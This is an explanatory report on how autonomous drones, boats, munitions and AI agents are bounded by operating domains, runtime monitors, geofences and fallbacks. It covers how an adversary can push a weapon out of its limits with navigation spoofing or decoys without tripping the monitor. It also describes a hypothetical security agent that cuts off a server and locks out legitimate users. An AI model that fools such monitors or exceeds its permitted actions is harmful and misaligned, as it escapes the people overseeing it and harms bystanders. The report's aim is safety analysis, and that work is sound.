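# Limits on autonomous military systems: operating domains, safe shutdown and the risk of sharing the methods

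## What does it mean to limit a military system that acts without supervision?

Autonomous military systems are machines, such as drones, boats, submarines and missiles, that carry out part of a mission without a person directing each step. Many are unarmed, but a few can select and attack a target after launch without any human contact. Armed forces limit these systems by setting in advance the conditions under which they may act on their own. Because conditions change after launch, these limits do little good unless the system can also detect when the required conditions no longer hold and respond in an acceptably safe way.

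Weapons that act without real-time guidance go back centuries, to booby traps and tripwires, but the numbers are new. In September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the scattered American drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the command is to reach initial operating capability by October 1, 2027, and to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and at scale. No force can assign an attentive operator to every drone in a very large fleet, so more and more depends on what the machines are allowed to do without supervision.

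### Who is watching

Two machines illustrate the differences. The first is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that flies to an area, circles in search of a target, and dives into the one it finds. The Israeli Harpy, which hunts for radar transmitters, has worked roughly this way since the early 1990s. The second is a hypothetical but ordinary patrol boat with no crew. It guards the approach to a naval base for two days at a time, reports passing vessels and follows unfamiliar ones. Its machine gun fires only on an operator's order.

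Under remote piloting, a person ashore steers the boat and makes every decision. Under supervision, the boat steers itself while an operator watches and can intervene. Unsupervised operation means that nobody is watching, or that nobody could intervene in time.

Military lawyers and planners often classify weapons by who selects the target. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known by its number, 3000.09, provides the standard American definitions. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This second category includes operator-supervised weapons, which let a person stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. The patrol boat can therefore steer itself unsupervised for two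 days without being an autonomous weapon system, because its gun fires only when ordered. A Harpy-type munition is an autonomous weapon system from launch, because it then selects and attacks targets on its own.

A supervised system also becomes an unsupervised one, whether or not anybody planned it, when it suffers a lost link, meaning that the radio or satellite connection to its operator drops. The Turkish Kargu-2 drone shows how hard the result can be to classify. Its maker, STM, says a human operator performs its precision strikes throughout. A 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection, and some analysts concluded that it had acted fully autonomously. STM disputes this. Noah Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026) recounts the case and also describes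 the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025. According to Ukrainian intelligence, it can find, select and attack a target without an operator.

### Why militaries want it anyway

Jamming is the most pressing reason to let drones act without supervision. *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, notes that drones in Ukraine became less effective from late summer 2024 as both armies got better at jamming radio links and faking satellite navigation signals. Ukrainian units went back to guiding some drones by wire. Over the Taiwan Strait, where the study predicts that China would also attack satellite links, a drone that needs its operator might not be useful for long.

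Other reasons for autonomy apply even without radio interference. Distance makes links slower and easier to cut. Machines can react faster than people, which matters when missiles arrive in salvos, and one operator cannot steer a hundred boats. Radio waves barely penetrate the sea, so a large uncrewed submarine such as the US Navy's Orca has to operate without continuous contact.

Although the Belfer Center study argues in favour of these weapons, it judges that American leaders would be unlikely to use fully autonomous ones during a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Each side would be trying to pressure the other without starting a war, and a machine's misjudged shot could start one.

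Once the communications link is cut, nobody can call the machine back. If political leaders agree a ceasefire while autonomous systems are out of contact, the systems may go on fighting, as Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre pointed out in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. British and American troops likewise fought the Battle of New Orleans after their governments had made peace, because the news travelled too slowly. But officers who meet something unforeseen can at least work out what their government would want, and may set aside an order that no longer makes sense, whereas a machine out of contact carries on with its programming. Any restraint that its commander would want later in the mission therefore has to be built in before the mission starts.

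### The parts of a limit

A system's operating domain is the full set of conditions in which it may act unsupervised, covering place, time, targets, surroundings and the state of the machine itself. An exit is the moment any of those conditions stops holding. A runtime monitor is the component that checks, while the system is running, whether it is still inside its operating domain. A fallback is the action the system takes on its own when it reaches an exit. It is meant to bring the system to a safe state, in which the system poses an acceptably low danger.

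Suppose the patrol boat is allowed to operate unsupervised inside a marked stretch of water, in moderate seas, for forty-eight hours, as long as it can fix its position to within fifty metres. (The numbers are made up.) Thirty-one hours into the patrol, it is following an unknown trawler when someone starts broadcasting false satellite navigation signals. The boat's computed position drifts from its true position until the error exceeds fifty metres.

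The boat has now left its operating domain, although nothing on board has detected it yet. An exit depends on where the boat is and the conditions around it, whether or not a sensor picks it up. Some minutes later, the runtime monitor compares the satellite position with the coastline on radar and finds that they disagree by several hundred metres. This triggers the fallback. The boat drops the pursuit, locks the gun, slows down, and steers by radar and compass towards a patch of water, clear of the shipping lane, that its operators chose before departure. There it enters its safe state, holding its position with its lights on and transmitting a call for instructions.

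Each step in this sequence can fail. In the minutes before the monitor detected the exit, the boat was following a trawler with a wrong position estimate, and it may have entered another country's waters. A more sensitive monitor would detect the exit sooner, but it would also end patrols over harmless glitches, and crews tend to switch off monitors that do this too often. The waiting area may be full of fishing boats that night. Whether a lost link counts as an exit depends on what the operators wrote down. It ends the mission if the boat must have a supervisor, but is an ordinary event if the boat is permitted to work alone.

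The last step is much harder for a loitering munition, which cannot stop and wait with its lights on. It is in the air, running out of fuel or battery, and carrying explosives, so every way of ending the flight involves some danger.

American policy already sets limits of this kind, though in different terms. The Department of Defense requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an attack within the time, area and other constraints that the commander intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the attack or get further input from an operator. If jamming cuts a munition off from its operator, the only option left is to end the attack.

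### An idea from driving

Much of this vocabulary comes from self-driving cars. SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued its standard on automated driving in January 2014. The 2021 revision, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, defines the operational design domain as the conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". ASAM, a standards body for the car industry, gives two examples. A slow shuttle might have a domain of fixed urban routes shared with cyclists and pedestrians, while a motorway system might be limited to four-lane divided roads in dry weather. A claim that either vehicle is safe applies only within its domain.

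The standard also includes a forerunner of the safe state, called the minimal risk condition. Even for cars, which can usually stop, a commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the term ambiguous.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed extending the operational design domain to AI systems of every kind. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the risks of a system that might do anything anywhere, because the list of possible harms is endless. Aviation regulators, for example, certify a particular design of aircraft against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization adopted the first global safety code for autonomous ships (IMO, 2026), but the code covers commercial vessels, so it does not apply to the patrol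 boat.

The analogy with driving is limited because the designer of a weapon, unlike a carmaker, has to assume that someone is deliberately manipulating the system's surroundings. An enemy studies the weapon to find out what confuses it, and has every reason to push it out of its operating domain without setting off the monitor, or to fake an exit from the domain so that the weapon returns home.

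### What it can do and what it may do

"Limit" has two meanings here that people often confuse. The first is what a system has been shown to do reliably. Militaries establish this through test and evaluation, the trials and analysis that come before a system enters service and ideally continue afterwards. The second is what a commander permits. The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the evidence supports relying on the system and its commander also allows it to act alone.

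The two sets change for different reasons. D grows when engineers run more trials, and may shrink when they alter the software or the enemy adopts a new countermeasure. P can change in an afternoon because of a ceasefire or a ferry timetable. The patrol boat might handle a crowded harbour well and still have orders to stay out of it. If it strays in, the fault lies in navigation or in the orders, not in its ability to avoid collisions. It is more dangerous for P to extend beyond D, as when a commander short of boats sends one out in seas twice as high as any in its trials. American policy forbids this in general terms by requiring commanders to use such weapons in a manner consistent with their design, testing and certification.

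Some military systems can do much more than they are permitted to do. According to Tan in Just Security, the American company Anduril's Altius drones can technically run a whole attack by themselves, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator who supervises. Yet the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision on every strike. Being able to run an attack doesn't prove that the drones can do it reliably, and Tan adds that such restrictions often reflect remaining technical weaknesses. Commanders limit what a system may do partly because they are unsure what it can do reliably.

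Tan also describes a case in which a commander's permission may no longer apply even though the machine still works. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the formation has scattered. The drones may still recognise tanks reliably, but it is unclear whether the commander's decision covers a lone tank in a wood when that tank may not have belonged to the original formation. Testing would not settle this, so someone has to decide beforehand what the permission covers.

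### Systems that learn

All this matters more for a machine that learns from data, as most systems that recognise objects in images now do, than for one running on rules that programmers wrote by hand. Engineers show such a learning system many labelled examples and adjust it until it gives the right answers. As Khlaaf puts it, the design determines "only how it learns, but not what it will learn". Nobody can tell from the design what the system will do with a picture unlike its examples, and the standard tools for proving that software behaves correctly do not work well on it.

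The resulting failures can be abrupt, because a classifier may not show the signs of trouble that an engine usually shows before it stops. For example, a patrol boat's classifier trained to recognise vessels from summer photographs may label a dinghy as a buoy, with full confidence, on a January morning when the sun is low and there is ice on the lens.

In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre called learned systems "unreliable and brittle" outside the narrow context of their design, and raised the possibility that deep learning might be too unreliable for safety-critical work even within its specifications. The technology has improved enormously since then, but later studies report similar problems. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, lists poor or biased data as a source of unpredictable results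 and finds that opacity and dependence on context make it hard to assess how far anyone should trust these systems. Tan (2026) names unanticipated interactions with the environment among the remaining vulnerabilities. These are general judgements without failure rates, so they are good evidence that the problem persists but poor evidence of its size.

This problem will probably persist longer in war than on the road, because self-driving cars collect data from ordinary traffic every day, while large wars between modern forces are rare. According to the Belfer Center study, intelligence from Chinese exercises is not enough to train weapons for a big conflict over Taiwan. Developers can fill the gap with synthetic data, but the trained system then amplifies any flaws in that data. However, the same study describes more encouraging work at MIT, in which drones that had learned to find objects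 in a summer forest could find them again in winter and in a city. This is real progress in handling changes of scenery, but handling an opponent's decoys is a different problem.

For a learned system, then, the edge of D is uncertain. Its designers can write down "daylight, moderate sea", but the system may fail under a condition that nobody thought to list.

A state that becomes good at setting these limits, detecting when a system has left them and choosing what the system should do then must decide whether to share its methods. Sharing them could help keep a rival's patrol boats and munitions within their limits, which would reduce accidents that could start a war neither side wants. But it would also make the rival's weapons more dependable, and commanders use dependable weapons more readily. Horowitz and Scharre raised this problem in their CNAS paper when they considered helping other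 countries test military AI, but they did not settle whether an adversary is more dangerous when its systems work or when they fail.

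## Which limits can be set, and how are they written down?

Planners can limit an unsupervised system by place, time, type of target, surroundings, number of attacks and the machine's own state. The machine can measure some of these with a cheap instrument, but somebody has to decide the others before launch because no onboard sensor can determine them.

### The parameters

The simplest limit is on where a machine may operate. A geofence is a boundary on a map that the software keeps the machine from crossing, such as one that keeps a patrol boat out of a neighbour's waters or a munition away from a town. The machine compares its computed position with stored coordinates, which is easy as long as the position is right. False satellite signals can shift the computed position by hundreds of metres, so a careful planner draws the fence well inside the real border.

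Time limits reduce the risk that a weapon acts on outdated information. A commander who approves an attack at two in the morning knows roughly where the enemy, the refugees and the friendly patrols are, but that knowledge becomes less accurate by the minute. A time limit also caps how long a machine out of contact can fight on after a ceasefire. An ordinary electronic clock drifts by only a second or two a day and needs no outside signal, so a time limit is probably the most dependable kind of limit.

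A limit on the type of target is meant to prevent attacks on the wrong things. But sensors measure signatures, such as a radar's pulse pattern or a vehicle's heat and shape. They don't measure who owns the vehicle, or whether it is carrying ammunition or patients. This matters less for an air-defence radar, because few other things transmit like one, than for a pickup truck, which looks the same whoever is driving it.

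Limits on surroundings keep a system in the weather and seas that its trials covered, and away from bystanders. A boat can measure waves with motion sensors, and a drone can work out the wind from the difference between its airspeed and its speed over the ground. Fog and ice are harder to measure because they degrade the camera needed to detect them. Civilians are the hardest to detect. A camera may pick out people in an open field, but it will miss those in a cellar or a bus. Planners can work around this only by choosing a place they believe is empty and a period short enough for that belief to stay true.

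A cap on the number of attacks limits how many times a mistake can be repeated. A classifier that mistakes one tractor for a missile launcher will probably do the same with the next tractor, and so will every other munition running the same software. A single machine can keep to a cap by counting its own shots. A cap on a whole swarm is harder to enforce, because the members must either exchange messages or each receive a share of the total before launch.

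The last parameter is the state of the machine's sensors, navigation, power and communications link. Built-in tests catch a dead camera or a low battery fairly well, but they are poor at catching faults that still produce plausible readings, such as a camera knocked two degrees out of alignment. The machine can detect that messages have stopped, but not whether the cause is a jammer, a hill or a destroyed headquarters.

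### The domain as a set

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, gives a compact mathematical version for cars. Take every attribute that matters and write down the range of values it can have. If those ranges are X₁ to Xₙ, then every possible combination of conditions is a point in the product

X = X₁ × X₂ × … × Xₙ.

A specification is a list of statements joined by "and", each comparing one attribute with one value. Shakeri's example has three: the road is a motorway, there are no pedestrians, and the speed is below 60 km/h. The design domain is the subset of X in which all the statements are true.

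A weapon needs two such subsets: D, the conditions that the evidence supports, and P, the conditions that the commander permits. The operating domain is their overlap:

O = D ∩ P.

Shakeri's example of a system "designed and only allowed to operate" on motorways doesn't separate design from permission, but this does little harm for a car. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the military case. It adds a second layer to a vehicle's design domain, specifying when the vehicle may weigh competing values itself and when it must hand the decision to someone else.

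Conditions change during a mission, so a written domain also needs rules for entering, staying and leaving. Let x(t) be the conditions at time t. The system may start to act alone only if x(t) lies in an entry set E, which is smaller than O, and it may continue until x(t) first leaves O. The margin between E and O prevents the system from switching on and off repeatedly when conditions hover near the limit of O. For example, if a munition may arm only when its position error is under 30 metres and must disarm when the error reaches 50, an error that wobbles around 50 will not repeatedly arm and disarm it. Whoever writes the domain must also decide whether a system that has left may re-enter without permission. That seems reasonable for an unarmed boat whose satellite signal has come back, but much less so for a munition.

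No list of conditions is complete, so its writers must also decide how to treat conditions it omits. Shakeri assumes that an attribute missing from the specification may take any value. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenODD, ASAM's format for written domains, has a restrictive mode, which excludes everything unlisted, and a permissive mode, which includes it. Because O is the overlap of D and P, a gap in D is harmless if P covers it. For example, engineers can leave out ceasefires, which don't affect how the munition flies, as long as the commander mentions them. The dangerous gaps are the conditions missing from both D and P. The restrictive mode is the better default for a weapon, but it helps only with attributes that somebody included in X, so the software can't exclude ice on the lens if nobody thought of it.

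Separate ranges are often not enough either, because one parameter changes what is acceptable in another. Aviation has long dealt with this through the flight envelope, which specifies the combinations of altitude and Mach number in which an aircraft type must work properly. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) uses the flight envelope as its example of an operational domain. A munition, for example, might fly at 30 metres per second and always have to be able to reach a disposal area 18 kilometres away, with a reserve of a fifth of the flying time. In still air the trip takes ten minutes, so it needs twelve minutes of battery. Against a headwind of 12 metres per second the trip takes nearly seventeen minutes, so it needs twenty. With fifteen minutes of battery left, the munition is inside its domain in still air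 but outside it in that wind. Statements that compare one attribute at a time with a fixed number cannot express this rule exactly. Engineers can get round this by setting the limit on a new attribute that the machine computes, the energy left on arrival.

### What civil standards add

The SAE definition of an operational design domain lists some kinds of restriction but gives no format for writing them down. ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, groups attributes in a hierarchy under three main headings, which are scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as other traffic. The standard requires a vehicle at the border of its domain to start a manoeuvre that minimises risk or to hand over to a user who is ready.

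The standard relies on ordinary language, which software cannot check. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) turns it into code, using a configuration language that Apple developed. In the paper's template, a lane must be between 2.7 and 3.2 metres wide, and the software rejects any other value. The direction of travel has no default, so the file cannot be completed until someone chooses left or right. A mission-planning computer could likewise refuse to load a munition's operating domain if it has no end time. Such checks catch missing and impossible values, but not plausible errors such as a search area drawn over the wrong village.

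IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* distinguishes a system's design domain from a ship's "operational envelope", which describes the ship's capabilities and limitations. Lloyd's Register, which classifies and certifies ships, explains that the envelope also covers system configurations, changes of state and the division of tasks between people and machines. *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer* (Fjørtoft and Rødseth, 2020) presented the envelope as a way to describe that division, because an operator called on for help needs time to understand the situation before acting. A stretch of water can therefore be inside a patrol boat's envelope when its operator can take over within a minute, but outside it when the operator is busy with eleven other boats.

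The code also defines an unsafe state, which covers a ship that has left its envelope because of a fault and has not reached a fallback state. A planner can make this less likely by starting from the fallback and working out where the system can operate and still reach it. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) does this for cars that a remote driver steers through places the automation cannot handle, such as roadworks. If the radio link fails there, neither the driver nor the automation can bring the car to a proper stop. Since nobody can guarantee the link, the paper limits the car to places where it could still carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre by itself. The equivalent rule for a munition would restrict it to places from which it can reach somewhere acceptable to end its flight.

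### Domains from data, and domains with probabilities

Experts usually write a domain before the system exists, and they can struggle to foresee how conditions interact. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose to derive it afterwards from recorded operation. Each recorded condition becomes an anchor point, surrounded by a score αᵢ that is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. A new condition x gets the combined score

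α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)),

and counts as inside the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold. With two nearby anchors that score 0.5 and 0.4, the total is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Developers set the threshold using records they have held back, so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of acceptable conditions. Where they have examples known to lie outside, the method shrinks the neighbouring scores until those examples fall below the threshold.

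The resulting region can take almost any shape, whereas a surface wrapped around all the records may enclose conditions that don't belong. Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and on an aviation case. The score measures how closely conditions resemble past ones that somebody has judged acceptable, so for a weapon the method is only as good as its records, which come mostly from exercises.

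A list of permitted conditions also leaves out how often each one occurs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with a classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. Its accuracy is 94 per cent when tested on 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86 per cent when those numbers are reversed. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, it is 90.7 per cent. Wiesbrock therefore attaches probabilities to the conditions in a domain and draws test cases in those proportions, using automatic train operation as the example.

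Military engineers already do something similar for ground vehicles. Felske and colleagues describe a NATO mobility standard, AMSP-06, that estimates the probability that a vehicle can cross a given piece of terrain, whereas older methods produced a single fixed result. It also allows each terrain input to be labelled as measured, inferred or notional. Mission planners could usefully add the same labels to a written operating domain, because readers can't otherwise tell whether a number came from a survey or a guess.

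### A written domain for a loitering munition

Suppose a brigade wants to destroy mobile air-defence radars on a headland before its own aircraft pass at 03:00. A reconnaissance drone flew over at 01:40 and found no civilians. The brigade plans to launch six Harpy-type munitions, each with the domain below. All the numbers are invented.

| Parameter | Written limit | Can the munition check it? |
|---|---|---|
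| Place | Attack only inside a box of 12 by 8 km | Yes, if its position is right |
| Navigation | Position error under 30 m to arm, under 50 m to stay armed | Partly; false signals can make the error look small |
| Time | Attack only from 02:10 to 02:50 | Yes, with its own clock |
| Target | A transmitter that matches one stored radar type in three separate readings | Partly; it can match the signal, but a good decoy also matches |
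| Civilians | Nobody within 150 m of the target | **No** |
| Weather | Wind under 12 m/s, no ice | Wind yes; ice only with a dedicated sensor |
| Number of attacks | One per munition, four for the group | Its own, yes; the group's, **not without a link** |
| Battery | Enough to reach the disposal area at sea with a fifth in reserve | Yes, as an estimate |
| Link | Not required, but a recall ends the attack | It can register silence, but not the cause |
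| Permission | No ceasefire, no friendly troops in the box | **Not without a link** |

The group limit is easy to fix because the brigade can launch four munitions and keep two on the ground. A ceasefire is harder to handle. If the link is down, the end time is the only protection, and a munition could attack up to forty minutes after the ceasefire takes effect.

The civilian limit depends entirely on the flight at 01:40. Suppose the nearest village is four kilometres from the box. Someone walking at five kilometres an hour reaches the edge in 48 minutes, at 02:28, and a car gets there in a few minutes if the road is open. Even with the road closed, the reconnaissance supports only the first eighteen minutes of the attack window. As written, every number in the table is legal and the file would pass an automatic check, but no evidence supports the civilian limit for more than half the window.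 The planners can end the window at 02:28 or send another drone just before the attack.

A munition can also stay within every limit in the table that it can check and still kill a shepherd. Khlaaf warns developers not to assume that meeting its requirements makes a system safe, because the requirements themselves can lead to harm. The brigade still has to consider what happens if the munition does exactly what the table allows.

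### Agents without a location

AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps and use other software as tools, have no position to fence in. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, suggest a substitute for agents that defend computer networks. Their domain is a subset of

assets × time windows × data sensitivity × permitted responses.

In their example, an agent may isolate an employee's test machine during normal supervised hours. It may not touch services that customers use, act during maintenance or migration, or cancel a whole organisation's passwords. The limit on responses restricts how far the damage from an error can spread, much as a geofence does for a boat.

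Kang and colleagues describe two hypothetical failures caused by a missing condition. In the first, an agent detects that a server is renaming files in bulk, which looks like ransomware, and cuts the server off. The activity was an approved migration, but nobody had entered the migration window in the agent's operating domain. In the second, a clock drifts after maintenance and one-time passwords start to fail across the organisation. The agent mistakes this for an attack and locks out legitimate users. Kang and colleagues propose that the agent revert to giving advice whenever information about planned changes is missing or old. They did not measure a deployed system.

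The scheme also lets the domain expand in an emergency. If there is a severe ransomware warning and fresh proof that the system is intact, the agent may temporarily be allowed to isolate a machine that is normally off limits. This makes sense for defenders who are short of time, but it gives an attacker a reason to fake the emergency. A military version would need to protect the conditions for expansion at least as well as the ordinary limits.

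*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "bounded mission envelope" for AI agents used in command and control, the work of directing forces. A force would trust an agent only for a stated role, such as advising or planning, in a stated context. Testers would sample situations that fall within that role and context, and report how much of the range they had covered. Such limits are needed now because in June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, a programme in which agents scan intelligence and present options to commanders.

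The machine's state is a much bigger part of an agent's operating domain than of a munition's. An agent may keep memories from earlier sessions, choose its own sources and gain new tools after certification, without a change in version number. Its written domain would therefore have to cover the permitted tools, sources and memory as well as the role. Software can enforce part of this by checking each proposed action just before it takes effect, for instance by blocking any order sent to a unit without an officer's approval. It cannot check in the same way whether a plan serves the commander's intent, because a goal in ordinary language is too vague for a program to prove that an action satisfies it.

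### Is war too open-ended to specify?

Richard and colleagues doubt how well the method will transfer from driving. Weather, road types and speeds are fairly easy to state, while the space in which commanders work is contested and "resists comparable specification". The objection applies to munitions too. Skoglund and colleagues describe how carmakers cope with endless variety partly by leaving out situations so improbable that the remaining risk is acceptable, but an enemy can make those situations common. Estimating the probability of each situation does not solve this, because an opponent who learns that a munition met few decoys in its trials will build more.

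One reply is to narrow the task so that the system has fewer situations to handle. For example, a ship's gun might be allowed to fire by itself only at objects approaching over open water at more than twice the speed of sound, and only during a ten-minute alert. Its designers would not have to account for tractors. In terms of the sets above, they would shrink P until D covers it, rather than try to extend D to the whole war. Richard and colleagues reach a similar position after reviewing 240 testing practices. They find that the record does not support broad claims about how a whole agentic system will behave, but that it could support narrower claims if the methods mature.

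Narrowing also helps because some limits hold even when the description of the world is wrong, so they can contain the harm from mistakes nobody predicted. If the four munitions over the headland misidentify every transmitter as a radar, they can still make only four attacks, in forty minutes, within 96 square kilometres, provided their navigation works.

But an enemy can still interfere with a narrow task, because a decoy that copies the right pulse pattern falls within the written domain. Narrowing the list of targets also does not protect a family sheltering beside a real radar, and it makes the weapon less useful. A commander whose munitions keep coming back without finding anything will want a larger search area and more time to search. The objection is therefore nearly decisive against a weapon meant to roam a battlefield and attack whatever looks hostile, but much weaker against a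 gun that shoots at missiles over open sea. Hunting vehicles among villages is the hard case, because the most important limit there is the one on civilians, and neither the munition's sensors nor an hour-old reconnaissance flight can establish that it holds.

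## How can a machine tell that it is leaving its limits?

A runtime monitor can check a time limit by reading a clock, and engineers can make this kind of direct check very dependable. No instrument measures "unfamiliar scene" or "civilians within 150 metres", so the monitor has to infer such conditions from camera images or radio signals, which may be misleading. In recent tests, monitors that relied on this kind of inference either missed many errors or rejected a large share of good inputs.

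### Reading and inferring

Limits on time, fuel and airspeed are easy to monitor, because the monitor only compares a number with a limit. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that engineers can verify and certify such rules. Position is harder to monitor reliably, because a receiver computes it from radio signals that an enemy can fake. Livingstone (2026) reports in *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* that Lithuania blames such faking for Ukrainian drones that strayed into NATO airspace.

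Weather lies in between. Sensors can measure light in lux and fog as visibility in metres, but the effect of those conditions on the machine's camera software matters more. For a car that parks itself, *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) uses a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another, to estimate from these measurements how likely the car's object detector is to work correctly. As fog thickens, the estimate falls step by step, even if no single reading has crossed a limit.

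The monitor can detect a degraded camera by checking for signs such as a loss of sharp edges, or by comparing the camera's data with radar data. To detect an unfamiliar scene, it must compare the scene with the software's training data.

A monitor that flags only unusual images can miss the danger to civilians, because a scene full of them can look familiar. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that a Russian Molniya drone chose its own target and killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6. Such a monitor would probably not have flagged a place as ordinary as a petrol station. Detecting people directly doesn't solve the problem either, because failing to detect anyone is weak evidence that nobody is there.

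### A geofence, step by step

NASA's Safeguard, an experimental device for small drones, shows how a careful geofence works. *SAFEGUARD*, a 2017 paper by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes three boundaries, one inside another. The outermost is the hard boundary, which the drone must never cross. The terminate boundary is inside it at a distance ε, the farthest the drone could travel after its motors were cut. The warning boundary is further in still, at a multiple of ε that the operator chooses.

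Before the flight, the operator loads the corners of the permitted area and data on how the drone flies. Safeguard then repeatedly estimates the drone's position and uses two methods to test whether it is inside each boundary. One method draws a line outwards from the drone and counts the edges it crosses. An odd number means the drone is inside. The other counts how many times the boundary winds around the drone. If the drone crosses the warning boundary, Safeguard signals the autopilot, which can still turn the drone back. If the drone crosses the terminate boundary, Safeguard triggers a separate mechanism that ends the flight.

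Safeguard runs on its own hardware because a geofence that shares a processor with the autopilot can fail along with it. Satellite navigation alone is not reliable enough, so the device also has a second source of position data, which in the tests was a network of ground transmitters. Safeguard does so little that the NASA team could prove mathematically that its boundary algorithms were correct, which would not be feasible for a whole autopilot.

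All this depends on leaving a large enough margin. The *Glossary* of dipul, the German government's drone platform, gives the margin as the sum of satellite error, position-holding error, map error, the distance flown before the drone reacts and the distance needed for the manoeuvre. A simplified version with three terms is enough to show what matters.

Suppose an aircraft flies straight at the fence at 50 metres per second. Two seconds pass before it begins to turn, which uses up 100 metres. It then banks at 45 degrees. The radius of a level turn is

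r = v² / (g × tan φ) = 50² / (9.81 × 1) ≈ 255 m,

where v is the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and φ the bank angle. After a quarter of a circle the aircraft is flying parallel to the fence, having advanced by one radius. If its position may be wrong by 30 metres, the margin has to be

100 + 255 + 30 = 385 m.

Speed matters most, because the turn radius grows with the square of the speed. At 25 metres per second, the same calculation gives only 144 metres. The formula also assumes still air. A wind of 12 metres per second towards the fence adds about 130 metres at the higher speed, because it carries the aircraft along during the delay and the turn. *Generating Airspace Geofence Boundary Layers in Wind*, by Stevens and Atkins, therefore calculates warning and override boundaries from both the vehicle's performance and its environment.

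### When the position is uncertain

If satellite navigation is lost, the aircraft has to estimate its position from its own motion, and small errors accumulate. Should the position error reach 600 metres, the margin becomes

100 + 255 + 600 = 955 m.

The aircraft flies as before, and the margin grows entirely because its position is uncertain. Inside a fence of 12 by 8 kilometres, a margin of 385 metres leaves 81 of the 96 square kilometres usable, while a margin of 955 metres leaves 61. An aircraft that stayed 700 metres from the fence would start well inside its domain but end up outside it as the margin grew.

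A warning zone of fixed depth gives faster drones less time to respond. *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (2026) simulates a zone one kilometre deep for drones flying at 5 to 50 metres per second, which gives the fastest twenty seconds and the slowest more than three minutes. A kilometre just covers the 955 metres, but not the extra 130 for wind.

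The error can grow quickly. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) puts the time that navigation by motion sensors alone stays useful at seconds to minutes, depending on the sensors' quality. If an accelerometer reads a constant 0.01 metres per second squared too high, the position error in metres is half that value times the square of the elapsed seconds. This fault alone produces an error of 18 metres after one minute and about 650 after six. Compass errors can be worse. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025) describes a competition-winning drone whose compass was wrong by up to 30 degrees in some areas. A drone that flew one kilometre with a 30-degree heading error would end up more than 500 metres from its intended position. The winning system corrected its drift by matching the terrain below against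 a map of heights, and in one flight it recovered from a 32-metre error in its starting position.

The monitor depends on the size of the position error, which nothing on board measures. Software usually estimates it from how well the sensors agree, but *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (2026) warns that the sensors can disagree only slightly when the actual error is large. A cautious designer can instead base the assumed error on the time since the last trustworthy fix, using the worst drift found in trials, so that the fence moves inward as time passes. This works against jamming, which plainly interrupts the signal, but false signals may leave the machine with no sign that its last fix was bad.

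### Recognising unfamiliar input

For software that learned from examples, the closest equivalent of a fence is a boundary around the kind of data it was trained on. The simplest monitors measure how far a new input is from that data. Suppose the patrol boat's training photographs have an average brightness of 120 with a standard deviation of 15. A frame with a brightness of 180 is four standard deviations above the average, so the monitor flags it.

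Real monitors use many properties at once, and these tend to vary together. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this:

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

Here x is the list of measurements for the new image, μ is their average over the training data, and the matrix Σ describes how much they vary and how they vary together. For example, having few edges may be normal for a dark image at dusk but could mean fog in a bright one. Another method measures the distance to the nearest few training examples, which works better when the data form several separate clusters.

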